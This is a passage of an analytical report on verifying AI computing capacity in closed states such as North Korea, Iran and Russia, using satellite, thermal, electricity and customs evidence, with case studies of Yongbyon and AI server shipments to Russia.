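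Photographs from April 2025 also showed that xAI had installed 35 gas turbines, although it had permission for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and local authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

An airplane flew over the site to photograph the 35 turbines. FAS says the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images, which is important for closed states, where the government can keep such aircraft out. But the count was evidence of a violation only because anyone could look up how many turbines xAI was allowed to have. A similar image from Iran would show the number of turbines, but there would be no public limit to compare it with.

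### A North Korean test case

North Korea recently put up a building at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The building is about the size of a small data center, and outsiders followed its construction closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has had no inspectors there since 2009, so it relied on satellite images and published material.

In *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, used satellite images to date the building's construction. CSIS says workers dug large square holes, of the kind used for concrete footings, in mid-December 2024. But it dates one of its images of the early work to December 9, so work may have started about a week earlier. The steel frame was going up by April 2025, and an image from June 6 shows the outside largely finished.

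The IAEA gave almost the same dates, December 2024 for the start and May 2025 for the completion of the exterior, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. The difference between May and early June is about what one would expect when analysts use images taken on different days.

The building's purpose was less certain. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it resembled the uranium enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. CSIS measured the new building at about 120 by 48 metres and the main one at Kangson at about 115 by 50. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, Lewis and Lair (2025) noted that the new building had a central hall 95 metres long and 24 metres wide, with offices and support rooms around it. A 2002 image of Kangson under construction shows a similar layout. Lewis and Lair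 thought the resemblance justified calling the new building a possible enrichment plant.

In March 2026 Grossi said that the power supply and cooling capacity were also similar to Kangson's. A month later, CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) described cooling units, fuel tanks, a probable standby generator and a line of electricity pylons leading to the site, but said no official statement had confirmed the building's purpose.

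These features would also have fitted a data center. Centrifuges, like AI chips, run around the clock and need a steady supply of electricity and cooling, and a long hall could hold server racks. The site had only one generator building instead of a long row of generators, but a small data center might not need more. The main evidence for enrichment was that the building stood 480 metres from the laboratory where North Korea separates plutonium and looked like a plant that analysts already knew.

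CSIS had reason to be cautious. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumch'ang-ni, but inspectors who visited in 1999 found empty tunnels.

North Korea itself provided the missing evidence at Yongbyon. On June 3, 2026, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a new plant. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) notes that state media did not give the plant's location. Five days later, Grossi said that the interior was consistent with the building at Yongbyon. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the verification organisation VERTIC also placed the plant there.

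The IAEA explained how it had identified the building in a report dated August 28, about 20 months after construction began. It had compared the photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images taken during construction, when more of the interior was visible, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency also used the photographs to estimate that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges.

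Later that autumn, the IAEA used satellite images to follow an extension of the plant from mid-September until its exterior was complete in late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Analysts already knew what the plant was for, so the extension was much easier to interpret than the original building had been.

A search for an AI data center in North Korea would lack most of these advantages. Analysts had watched Yongbyon for decades and had Kangson for comparison, and the government wanted the world to see its new centrifuges. It might not want to show off its AI chips. Even Kangson was not publicly identified until 2018, when researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies recognised it, 16 years after a satellite had photographed it under construction.

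## Estimating power draw and computing capacity

Once analysts think a building is a data center, they can estimate its power draw from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity has to roughly match the power the chips use.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From these it built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, in megawatts, from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI then calculates the IT power:

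IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the total facility power.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. Its value is between 1 and the peak PUE.

The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

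Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one chip. The server overhead covers the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and Epoch AI takes it from data sheets for Nvidia servers. The IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at a factor of 1.14. For non-Nvidia servers, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power.

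The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheets normally give a chip speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that most calculations can't use. Analysts have to halve that figure, or their estimate of a site's computing capacity will be twice as high as it should be.

Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200 chips. If it knows the number of chips, it can reverse the calculation to estimate IT power, which it considers more reliable than counting fans.

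### Seven towers in Omaha

The seven cooling towers at one of Google's Omaha buildings each have two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts each.

A permit document allowed Epoch AI to check this figure. It lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

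144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which confirms the size of the towers but not how much power the chips use. Epoch AI assumes by default that Google's peak PUE is about 1.2, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, and the formula would give the building 175 to 211 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's directory lists each Omaha building at only 79 megawatts. That estimate also used regulatory filings and chip data, which presumably lowered it. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their rated capacity. An analyst with only the image would probably have overestimated the building's power by more than a factor of two.

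The three finished buildings have a combined peak speed of 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 199,000 H100e. Epoch AI assigns the same power figure to each building, but newer chips do more work per watt, so the first added 40,000 H100e, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000. It expects a fifth building, due in 2028, to add 401,000. The first and fifth buildings could look almost identical from above, even though the fifth would have ten times the computing capacity.

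### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 100 megawatts would therefore usually have between 71 and 140 megawatts. The cooling model can be off by more, because the same unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as predicted, depending on how the operator runs it (for instance, how fast its fans turn).

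Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its model's predictions almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where Epoch AI learned it, and the other predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so the model would probably do worse on unfamiliar sites.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment it had taken for cooling towers was air-cooled condensers.

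Other evidence can limit such errors. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six sources on power, including direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. Estimates from these sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI uses 147. In a closed state, an analyst might have only one of these types of source and no way to check whether its estimate was too high.

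The model may also be less accurate outside the United States. Chillers remove less heat on hot days, so a site in southern Iran might need more of them than an American site with the same load. A site in Siberia could use cold outside air for much of the year and need fewer. Fan size may relate differently to capacity in equipment from manufacturers missing from Epoch AI's data. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

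The same report cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images show little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. FAS accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. The Omaha and Wisconsin cases suggest allowing for an error of at least a factor of two in such estimates when no other records are available.

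### A hypothetical site with unknown chips

Suppose a satellite image of a closed state shows a building with ten air-cooled chillers, and the model predicts a capacity of 1.4 megawatts for each. The analyst doesn't know the building's PUE or which chips it holds. The table applies the formulas to three cases, with the cooling overhead set halfway between 1 and the PUE. It uses Nvidia's power ratings of 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 1,000 for the newer B200, and applies the factor of 1.74 to all three for simplicity.

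| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling capacity | 7 MW | 14 MW | 28 MW |
| Peak PUE | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Cooling overhead | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| IT power | 5.0 MW | 11.7 MW | 25.5 MW |
| Total facility power | 9.0 MW | 16.3 MW | 30.5 MW |
| Chip | A100 | H100 | B200 |
| IT power per chip | 0.70 kW | 1.22 kW | 1.74 kW |
| Number of chips | 7,200 | 9,600 | 14,600 |
| Computing capacity | 2,300 H100e | 9,600 H100e | 33,000 H100e |

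The high estimate is more than 14 times the low one, but the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in cooling, overhead and chip type are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a narrower range of roughly 4,000 to 22,000 H100e.

The PUE contributes the least to this range. It would matter more if the analyst started from the power supply. A site that draws 20 megawatts in total has 16.7 for computing at a PUE of 1.2, but only 11.1 at 1.8. The type of chip matters more in either case, and an import record might identify it.

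All of these figures describe what the building could support. The racks may be empty despite the ten chillers outside if the operator has not been able to get the chips. The building could also contain ordinary servers or cryptocurrency miners, in which case its AI capacity is close to zero.

### Heat from a working site

Thermal infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Warm surfaces give off more infrared radiation than cool ones, and a satellite can measure the difference by day or night when the sky is clear.

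The best free thermal images come from the American satellites Landsat 8 and 9, which together pass over each place about every eight days. Each pixel covers about 100 by 100 metres, or 10,000 square metres. If a 10-megawatt data center fits within one pixel, its heat averages 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full midday sunlight. Most of that heat leaves in moving air and doesn't warm the surfaces the satellite measures, so the thermal signal is much weaker.

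In a University of Wisconsin poster, Friedland (2025) showed Landsat images in which an Atlanta data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings. The work is exploratory, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often the method would miss a data center or mistake a sunlit warehouse for one.

The best test of thermal imagery in a closed state comes from North Korea. Beyond Parallel, a CSIS project on Korea, compared 29 Landsat images of the Yongbyon nuclear complex with other reports of when its two reactors were running. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* reports strong heat in eight of the months from January 2022 to March 2024, but weak heat in seven others when at least one reactor was running. On February 7, 2023, no heat stood out, although an image from three days earlier had shown cooling water leaving the smaller reactor.

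Beyond Parallel found no false positives (strong heat signals while the reactors were off) and concludes that a strong signal is good evidence of operation. This is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because the report discusses only three images from reported interruptions. A method with a 30% false positive rate would produce no false positives in three such images about a third of the time. The reactor may also have been running in one of the three, taken on April 17, because cooling water was reportedly flowing from April 12 to April 20.

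Season and weather also affect the images. When the river beside the reactors runs low in winter, exposed rocks warmed by the sun can look like warm discharge. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) adds that wind can carry heated air 120 to 150 metres, enough to make a neighbouring building look warm.

The reactors are an imperfect stand-in for a data center because they release much of their heat into the river. Yongbyon's older uranium enrichment plant, a centrifuge hall, is a closer match, but its thermal signals were often ambiguous or contradicted other reports. Beyond Parallel attributes this partly to roofing that absorbs heat. Even when the signal is clear, thermal images can't show which process is producing the heat, as Beyond Parallel notes.

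Since mid-2025, the smaller reactor's building has looked surprisingly cold. Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, reports that on December 21, 2025 its surface measured −5 to −6 °C, while the river was at 0 to −1 °C. Melted ice along the bank suggested warm water was still flowing out. The analyst, Bruce Songhak Chung, thinks North Korea insulated the building during a renovation that summer, to save energy or to hide the heat. A new metal roof might also explain the reading, because bare metal gives off little infrared and looks colder than it is.

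Chung took the warm water as evidence that both reactors were running. But the IAEA's director general had said in November that the larger one had probably been shut down since early August (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025, *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*). Warm water can show that something upstream is producing heat, but it can't always show which machine is producing it.

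### Sharper thermal images

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which fit into one Landsat thermal pixel. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to ESA.

In those few months it photographed Yongbyon several times. SatVu's own *Use case* (2024) reports little heat on October 28, haze that blurred the picture on November 17, and clear warmth at both reactors on November 23. 38 North argued from the images and the warmth of an electrical switchyard that the larger reactor was in testing or early operation. A 100-metre pixel would have blended the switchyard with its surroundings.

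SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images often reveal when a data center starts up, days or weeks before an announcement. It also describes the service as continuous, close to real time and independent of the weather, but SatVu's own report of haze at Yongbyon contradicts the claim about weather. SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it made these claims, as Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* points out. Its example image, of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, was an old one from HotSat-1.

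HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, according to WMO's *Satellite*. Its first published images show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. SatVu says one of them showed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The image is a good example of what SatVu sells, but it is a single case, chosen by SatVu, at a site whose purpose was already known.

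*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper on possible treaties, suggests that infrared images could help find hidden AI data centers, especially alongside inspections of suspect sites. Its proposals are meant for cooperating states. Without inspections, analysts would be unable to explain why a building in Iran appeared warm in infrared images.

### Lights at night

Researchers also use night lights to study electricity supply, mostly with VIIRS, an American satellite instrument that passes over at about 1:30 a.m. In June 2026, Pyongyang's average brightness was 2.274 units, compared with 3.069 for Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia's capital, according to 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026). North Korea as a whole had become brighter over the previous three years, which suggests that its power supply had improved.

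Night-time brightness shows how much light a place gives off, which may not match how much electricity it uses. Daily NK's *Behind Sinuiju’s brighter nights, a widening electricity divide* (2026) found that brightness on Wihwa Island, near the Chinese border, rose from about 4 to between 46 and 48 in the two years to April 2026. The cause was a new greenhouse farm, which uses lamps to help plants grow. A data center has few windows and needs little outdoor lighting, so it could look much darker than the greenhouses even if it used far more power.

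Estimates for the same greenhouse site can also differ by method. At North Korea's largest greenhouse farm, thermal images suggested that less than half of the capacity was in use, according to Radio Free Asia's *Heat maps show largest greenhouse farm in North Korea* (2026). Images of the vegetation suggested that 65% to 75% was in use.

A sudden loss of light can at least show which areas share a power supply. After floods in the summer of 2024, the area around the border city of Sinuiju went dark, and an analyst told Radio Free Asia that the floods had probably damaged transmission lines and substations. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery suggest floods damaged North Korea’s power grid* also reported darkness in a district of Pyongyang. A suspected data center that stayed warm during such an outage would presumably have its own generators or a protected line.

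### Power lines, power plants and national statistics

Power lines and substations set an upper limit on how much a site can draw from the grid. The remote North Korean town of Kim Hyong Jik has only one supply line, which is probably too weak even for the town, according to 38 North. A large data center there would need a new line or its own power plant, and either could appear in satellite images. The limit is less useful in a city with several lines, because an observer can't see how much power each building gets.

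Signs of activity at a power plant have the same weakness. On March 13, 2024, Landsat recorded noticeable warmth at Yongbyon's heating and power plant. This suggests that the plant was operating but doesn't show which buildings it supplied.

National statistics are even less precise. Iran's peak electricity demand exceeds 70,000 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt data center would account for about 0.014% of it. One June, demand was 9,800 megawatts higher than a year earlier, an increase almost a thousand times the load of such a data center. Iran International's *Iran's New Record High Electricity Consumption Hard To Explain* found that neither hot weather nor industry readily explained the rise.

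The internet shutdown of June 2025 provided a better measurement. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025) reports that Iran's electricity use fell by 2,400 megawatts. The state power company, Tavanir, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal cryptocurrency miners shutting down. That comes to about 2.7 kilowatts per machine, within the 2 to 3.5 kilowatts that an Iranian official gave as typical. But Tavanir may have calculated the number of machines from the drop, in which case the agreement is not evidence for its estimate. The country was also at war, and closed offices and factories would have reduced demand too.

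Still, changes in power use during the shutdown could help distinguish cryptocurrency mines from AI clusters. Miners need an internet connection to receive new work and submit results, while an AI cluster can keep training on data it already has. A large load that did not fall during the shutdown is therefore less likely to be an ordinary mine. Outsiders would need electricity data for each district to use this test, but only the national total is public.

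### Loads that look alike

Data centers draw almost the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Utilities can look for this flat pattern in their records, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other users share it, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and large hospitals.

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish from data centers, because they are also buildings full of computers. The United States has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The Rockdale mine uses about 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's thermal image of the mine shows heat from cooling equipment, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*), much as an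 image of an AI data center would.

An analyst who mistakes a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data center could overestimate a country's AI computing capacity by thousands of H100 equivalents, because mining chips can't run AI models. Backup generators might help tell the two apart, since a mine loses only some income when the power fails and so has less need for them. But some large AI sites now have little backup power too.

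Even Iran's government, which controls the grid, has struggled to find illegal cryptocurrency mines. In 2021, 85% of mining in Iran was unlicensed, and the authorities used spies to look for machines hidden in places like homes and mosques, according to Fortune (2021). The 50 licensed centers drew only 209 megawatts in total, or about 4 megawatts each. By 2025, Tavanir, the state power company, was offering rewards of up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for tips, and said hidden mines were especially hard to identify in large industrial areas.

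A small load can still be noticeable if the local grid is weak. In July 2025, officials found 108 cryptocurrency mining machines in an abandoned factory near Ahvaz, in southwestern Iran. The machines would have used less than 0.4 megawatts, but they caused voltage drops across the area, and residents complained. A foreign observer would be unlikely to hear of such complaints unless the local press reported them. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power.

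### What North Korea can spare

North Korea generated 25.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 4.2% of South Korea's output, according to a South Korean estimate in The Korea Times (2026). This is an average of about 2,900 megawatts. A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 0.88 terawatt-hours, or 3.5% of the country's total.

Power stations would have to generate about 122 megawatts to deliver 100 to the site, because North Korea loses 18.3% of its electricity in transmission, according to NK Insider's *2026*. The five Orangchon hydroelectric stations, which North Korea took 41 years to complete, have a combined capacity of 134 megawatts. They could not supply the site on their own all year, because rivers freeze or run low in winter. The operator would need coal power or a large share of the grid's winter supply.

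National electricity statistics would probably not reveal the site. Foreign estimates of North Korea's electricity supply in 2020 range from 14 to 23.9 terawatt-hours, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023). The difference is about 11 times what the site would use in a year.

Trade data might be more useful. North Korea sold China 413 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2021, an average of 47 megawatts. If it used that electricity for a data center instead, the sales would disappear from Chinese customs statistics, but a drought or a broken turbine could also stop them.

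These shortages make North Korea less likely to build a large hidden data center, and would make one easier to notice. A 100-megawatt load would probably require new lines, a dedicated power plant or cuts to other users, and analysts already watch the country's power stations closely. In Iran or Russia, the same load could draw on a much larger grid with many more industrial users.

North Korea's electricity shortage is much less of an obstacle to a data center of a few megawatts than to a large one. Ten megawatts is about 0.35% of the country's average output, and the state gives the military and industry priority over households. Daily NK reports that some export factories in Sinuiju receive power around the clock while nearby homes get a few hours a day. A small cluster at a military base or favoured factory could use the same supply, and from outside it would look like another priority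 customer.

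## Procurement, customs and company records

A cluster of a few megawatts can look like any other building from above, but someone had to buy its servers, ship them and probably declare them at a border, and each step can leave a record.

### What a trade record contains

An importer files a customs declaration for each shipment. Analysts work mainly with these fields:

| Field | What it shows | How it can mislead |
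| --- | --- | --- |
| Product code | The type of goods, in an international system of six-digit codes | An AI server can have the same code as an ordinary one |
| Description | Free text, sometimes with the maker, model and chips | May say only "computer equipment", or name a false product |
| Quantity | Number of units, often with the weight | A "unit" can be a chip, a circuit board or a whole rack |
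| Value | The declared price | The importer may declare less than it paid |
| Sender and receiver | The companies on each side of the border | Either may be an intermediary |

An AI server can cost more than $200,000, many times the price of an ordinary server, so the declared value per unit may identify one even when the description is vague. This method fails if the whole declaration is false. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that Chinese chip sellers have told journalists they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

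Analysts can sometimes catch false or missing declarations by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could be innocent, since Malaysia may record a shipment through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while China records it as an import from Malaysia.

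### From the maker to the end user

An analyst tracing a server starts with the export record that lists its first distributor. If the distributor sells the server abroad, the export record from the distributor's country lists a new sender and receiver. The analyst links the two records by model, quantity and date. Serial numbers would make the link nearly certain, but they rarely appear in commercial trade data.

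The last customs record names the importer in the destination country, often a trading company. Customs does not record later domestic sales, so the analyst needs other documents to trace them.

Company registers list a company's directors, owners and address, and often its accounts. If a company with one employee and no website imports $50 million of servers a few months after its founding, it is probably buying for someone else. Two importers with the same director may be one business.

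Public tenders are more useful for finding the end user. A state body that invites bids has to describe what it wants, sometimes down to the chip model, and usually says where to deliver it. The award notice adds the supplier and the price. Neither document proves that the hardware arrived. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on chip purchases by institutions that American rules were supposed to prevent from getting them.

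Court filings from a criminal case or a dispute over a late delivery can contain emails and invoices that no company would publish. Job advertisements are weaker evidence. An advertisement for someone to run a cluster of H100 servers in a particular city reveals the chip and the location, but the employer may not have bought the cluster yet.

### 1,111 servers from an Indian drug company

The best-documented shipment of AI hardware to any of the three countries came from a pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences. *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, based on data from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD. The data included specifications for 998 of the servers, which showed that they contained Nvidia H100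 chips.

This server model normally holds eight AI chips, so the 998 servers would contain 7,984 H100s. The other 113 servers may have held AMD chips. If they also held eight chips each, the total would be 8,888, which matches the figure of nearly 9,000 in Grunewald and Fist.

At 1.22 kilowatts of IT power per H100, the 998 servers would need about 9.7 megawatts. A single building housing them all would be close to the size at which Clymer's classifier began to recognise data centers in satellite images. They might well go unnoticed in such images if they were split among three or four buildings, but the customs records would be the same.

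The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S. LLC, according to TechSpot. The published trade data don't show who uses the servers or whether the servers are all in one place.

The records were probably so detailed because the exporter had little reason to hide anything. India considered the exports legal, although the United States and the European Union restrict such sales to Russia. The Decoder also reports that Shreya borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank, between 2011 and 2013. The loans show an old business tie to Russia but don't explain why a drug company began to sell AI servers a decade later.

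The United States sanctioned Shreya on October 30, 2024, three days after the investigation appeared. The sanctions give other exporters a reason to disclose less in their customs declarations.

### Russian imports since then

In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published a broader analysis of customs data. It found that Russia had imported about $108 million worth of Nvidia products since 2022, according to Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*. More than 300 companies had supplied them, most only once, which limits the usefulness of sanctions lists. NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026) reports that most of the companies were in China and that about 80 were already under American or European sanctions.

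Yle traced individual shipments. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* describes one that left Türkiye for Mayak, a St. Petersburg company under EU sanctions. The documents list a small Finnish company, Finnlife, as the logistics intermediary. Finnlife's owner says that the company broke no rules and that EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments. Another Finnish company, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips to Mayak at least once, and its chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions.

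Yle's total of $108 million is hard to reconcile with the Indian case. Shreya's servers alone were worth an estimated $300 million, almost three times what Yle found for all suppliers over more than four years. This is likely because customs records usually name the maker of the whole product. A search for Nvidia would find a box of Nvidia cards but could miss the same cards inside a server declared as a Dell. Yle's total is therefore best read as a minimum for goods declared under Nvidia's name.

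The $108 million total in Yle's data is also a poor measure of AI computing capacity, because it includes Jetson boards, small computers for robots and drones. Investigators have found these boards in the wreckage of Russian weapons. If the whole sum had been spent on servers at Shreya's average price of $260,000, it would have bought about 415 servers, containing about 3,300 chips. The real numbers must be lower.

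Sellers' advertisements are a more recent source. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, from November 2026, identified several Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on Telegram. On October 12, one company, Runli Tech, advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong.

With eight chips each, these servers would provide roughly 1,500 H100e and use a little over one megawatt. An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the goods, and resellers have a reason to exaggerate. But WireScreen also found trade data on the website 52WMB showing that Runli Tech had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years.

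On November 16 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. Three days later, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export. RBC-Ukraine also cites an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into H100 and H200 shipments to Russia through Chinese shell companies. The intermediaries ran short of stock and tried to order from an American company, which refused. These events suggest the route has been disrupted, but no published figure measures the drop in deliveries.

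### What Russia no longer publishes

Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022. It later resumed publishing totals for broad groups of goods, without a breakdown by country. Since 2022 the government has also let organisations under sanctions keep their tenders off the public procurement website, and has let companies at risk of sanctions hide their owners and directors in the company register. The records therefore have the largest gaps for the buyers that most interest investigators.

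Researchers can still get customs data from the records of Russia's trading partners, such as India, or by buying individual Russian declarations from commercial vendors, which don't always explain how they get them. The newspaper Nikkei Asia used these data to analyse trade in 2022, after the official statistics had closed. According to Grunewald and Fist, it found that American chips worth more than $570 million had reached Russia from China that year, up from $51 million in 2021.

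A customs-data vendor can lose its source without telling its customers, and the missing records would look like a fall in imports. Comparing two vendors helps only if they have different sources. For tenders, researchers can search copies saved before 2022 and notices that smaller public bodies, such as universities and regional governments, still publish.

### Iran: court cases and sanctions notices

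Much of the public evidence on Iran's hardware imports comes from American prosecutors and the US Treasury. The most instructive case involves ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2012 Reuters reported on a packing list of more than 900 pages for a system ZTE sold to Iran's largest telecommunications company. The list included computer products from American companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Oracle.

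ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017. Prosecutors said it had shipped about $32 million of American items to Iran between 2010 and 2016. It had included these items on the packing lists inside the shipments but left them off its customs declarations, so a search of customs data would have missed them.

Sanctions notices are short and usually appear without the underlying documents. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Informatics Services Corporation, the technology arm of Iran's central bank, along with front companies in the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye. The Treasury said the network had obtained goods and technology from more than two dozen American companies. Such notices identify the buyer and the route, but seldom the quantity or delivery address.

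Neither case describes a purchase of AI chips, so they show how Iranian buyers have obtained foreign computers but not how much AI computing capacity the country has. Tenders might provide some of that information. Iranian state bodies publish them in Persian on Setad, an electronic procurement system, and a request for servers could name the ministry, the number of machines and the city. But an agency that wanted restricted chips would have good reason to buy them privately, and foreign readers lose access to Iranian websites during an internet shutdown.

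### North Korean graphics cards

A 2017 UN Security Council resolution bans exports of machinery and electronics to North Korea, so customs records of legal trade should include no servers. Researchers have instead looked for mentions of computing hardware in scientific papers. In their papers, AI researchers often name the graphics card they used, because readers need to know this to judge how fast a program runs.

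South Korea's government-funded Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) used this kind of evidence in a report dated November 30, 2025. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) reports the institute's finding that North Korea had worked since the late 1990s on algorithms for tasks such as face recognition and speech synthesis, designed to run on little power and data. The Shib Daily's *North Korea Uses Banned Nvidia GPUs to Supercharge Crypto Theft Efforts* gives the report's English title as *Analysis of North Korea's AI Status and Policy Considerations*.

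English-language press accounts say some of the studies used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700", a card Nvidia has never sold. This is most likely the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, with two digits switched. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* repeats the number and also names a "Pyongyang Lee University", which looks like a mistranslation of the Korean for a university of science. These errors suggest the English accounts share a faulty translation, though the wrong number could also come from the INSS report or a North Korean paper.

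If the card was an RTX 2070, it is weak evidence of a serious AI program. The RTX 2070 is a gaming card that millions of people bought, and matching the peak 8-bit speed of one H100 would take about 16 of them. It is banned for North Korea only because nearly all computer hardware is.

Later accounts made the finding sound much stronger. In *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, Patrick mentions that cryptocurrency hacks cost $172.5 million in November 2025, mostly because of flaws in code. That total covers all hackers. *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, then presents North Korea's AI tools as having contributed to those losses.

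Research papers also can't show where a graphics card was located. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found that North Koreans were still doing joint AI research with foreign universities and individuals, especially in China, the United States and South Korea, so a computer described in a joint paper may belong to the foreign partner. Military units rarely publish, so the best hardware might never appear in a paper.

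A source in China told Daily NK that North Korean trading companies were buying much more powerful hardware, top-of-the-line GPUs, and smuggling it across the border from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin. The source said the GPUs were for powerful state agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. According to the report, such GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which suggests they are data center chips. But the report relies on one anonymous source and gives no model or quantity. Border photographs, Chinese company records or a second source could strengthen it.

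### After the UN Panel of Experts

Until 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea could have followed up such a report. The Security Council created the Panel in 2009 to monitor sanctions on the country, and it published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. It could question governments and companies on the Council's behalf, and its reports often reproduced shipping papers, photographs and the replies it received. Its members included experts from Russia and China, which made its findings harder for those countries to dismiss.

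In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate while the Panel was investigating arms transfers between North Korea and Russia. Eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to continue the work. Most of North Korea's computer hardware probably passes through China, but China is not a member of the MSMT, so the new team has less access there.

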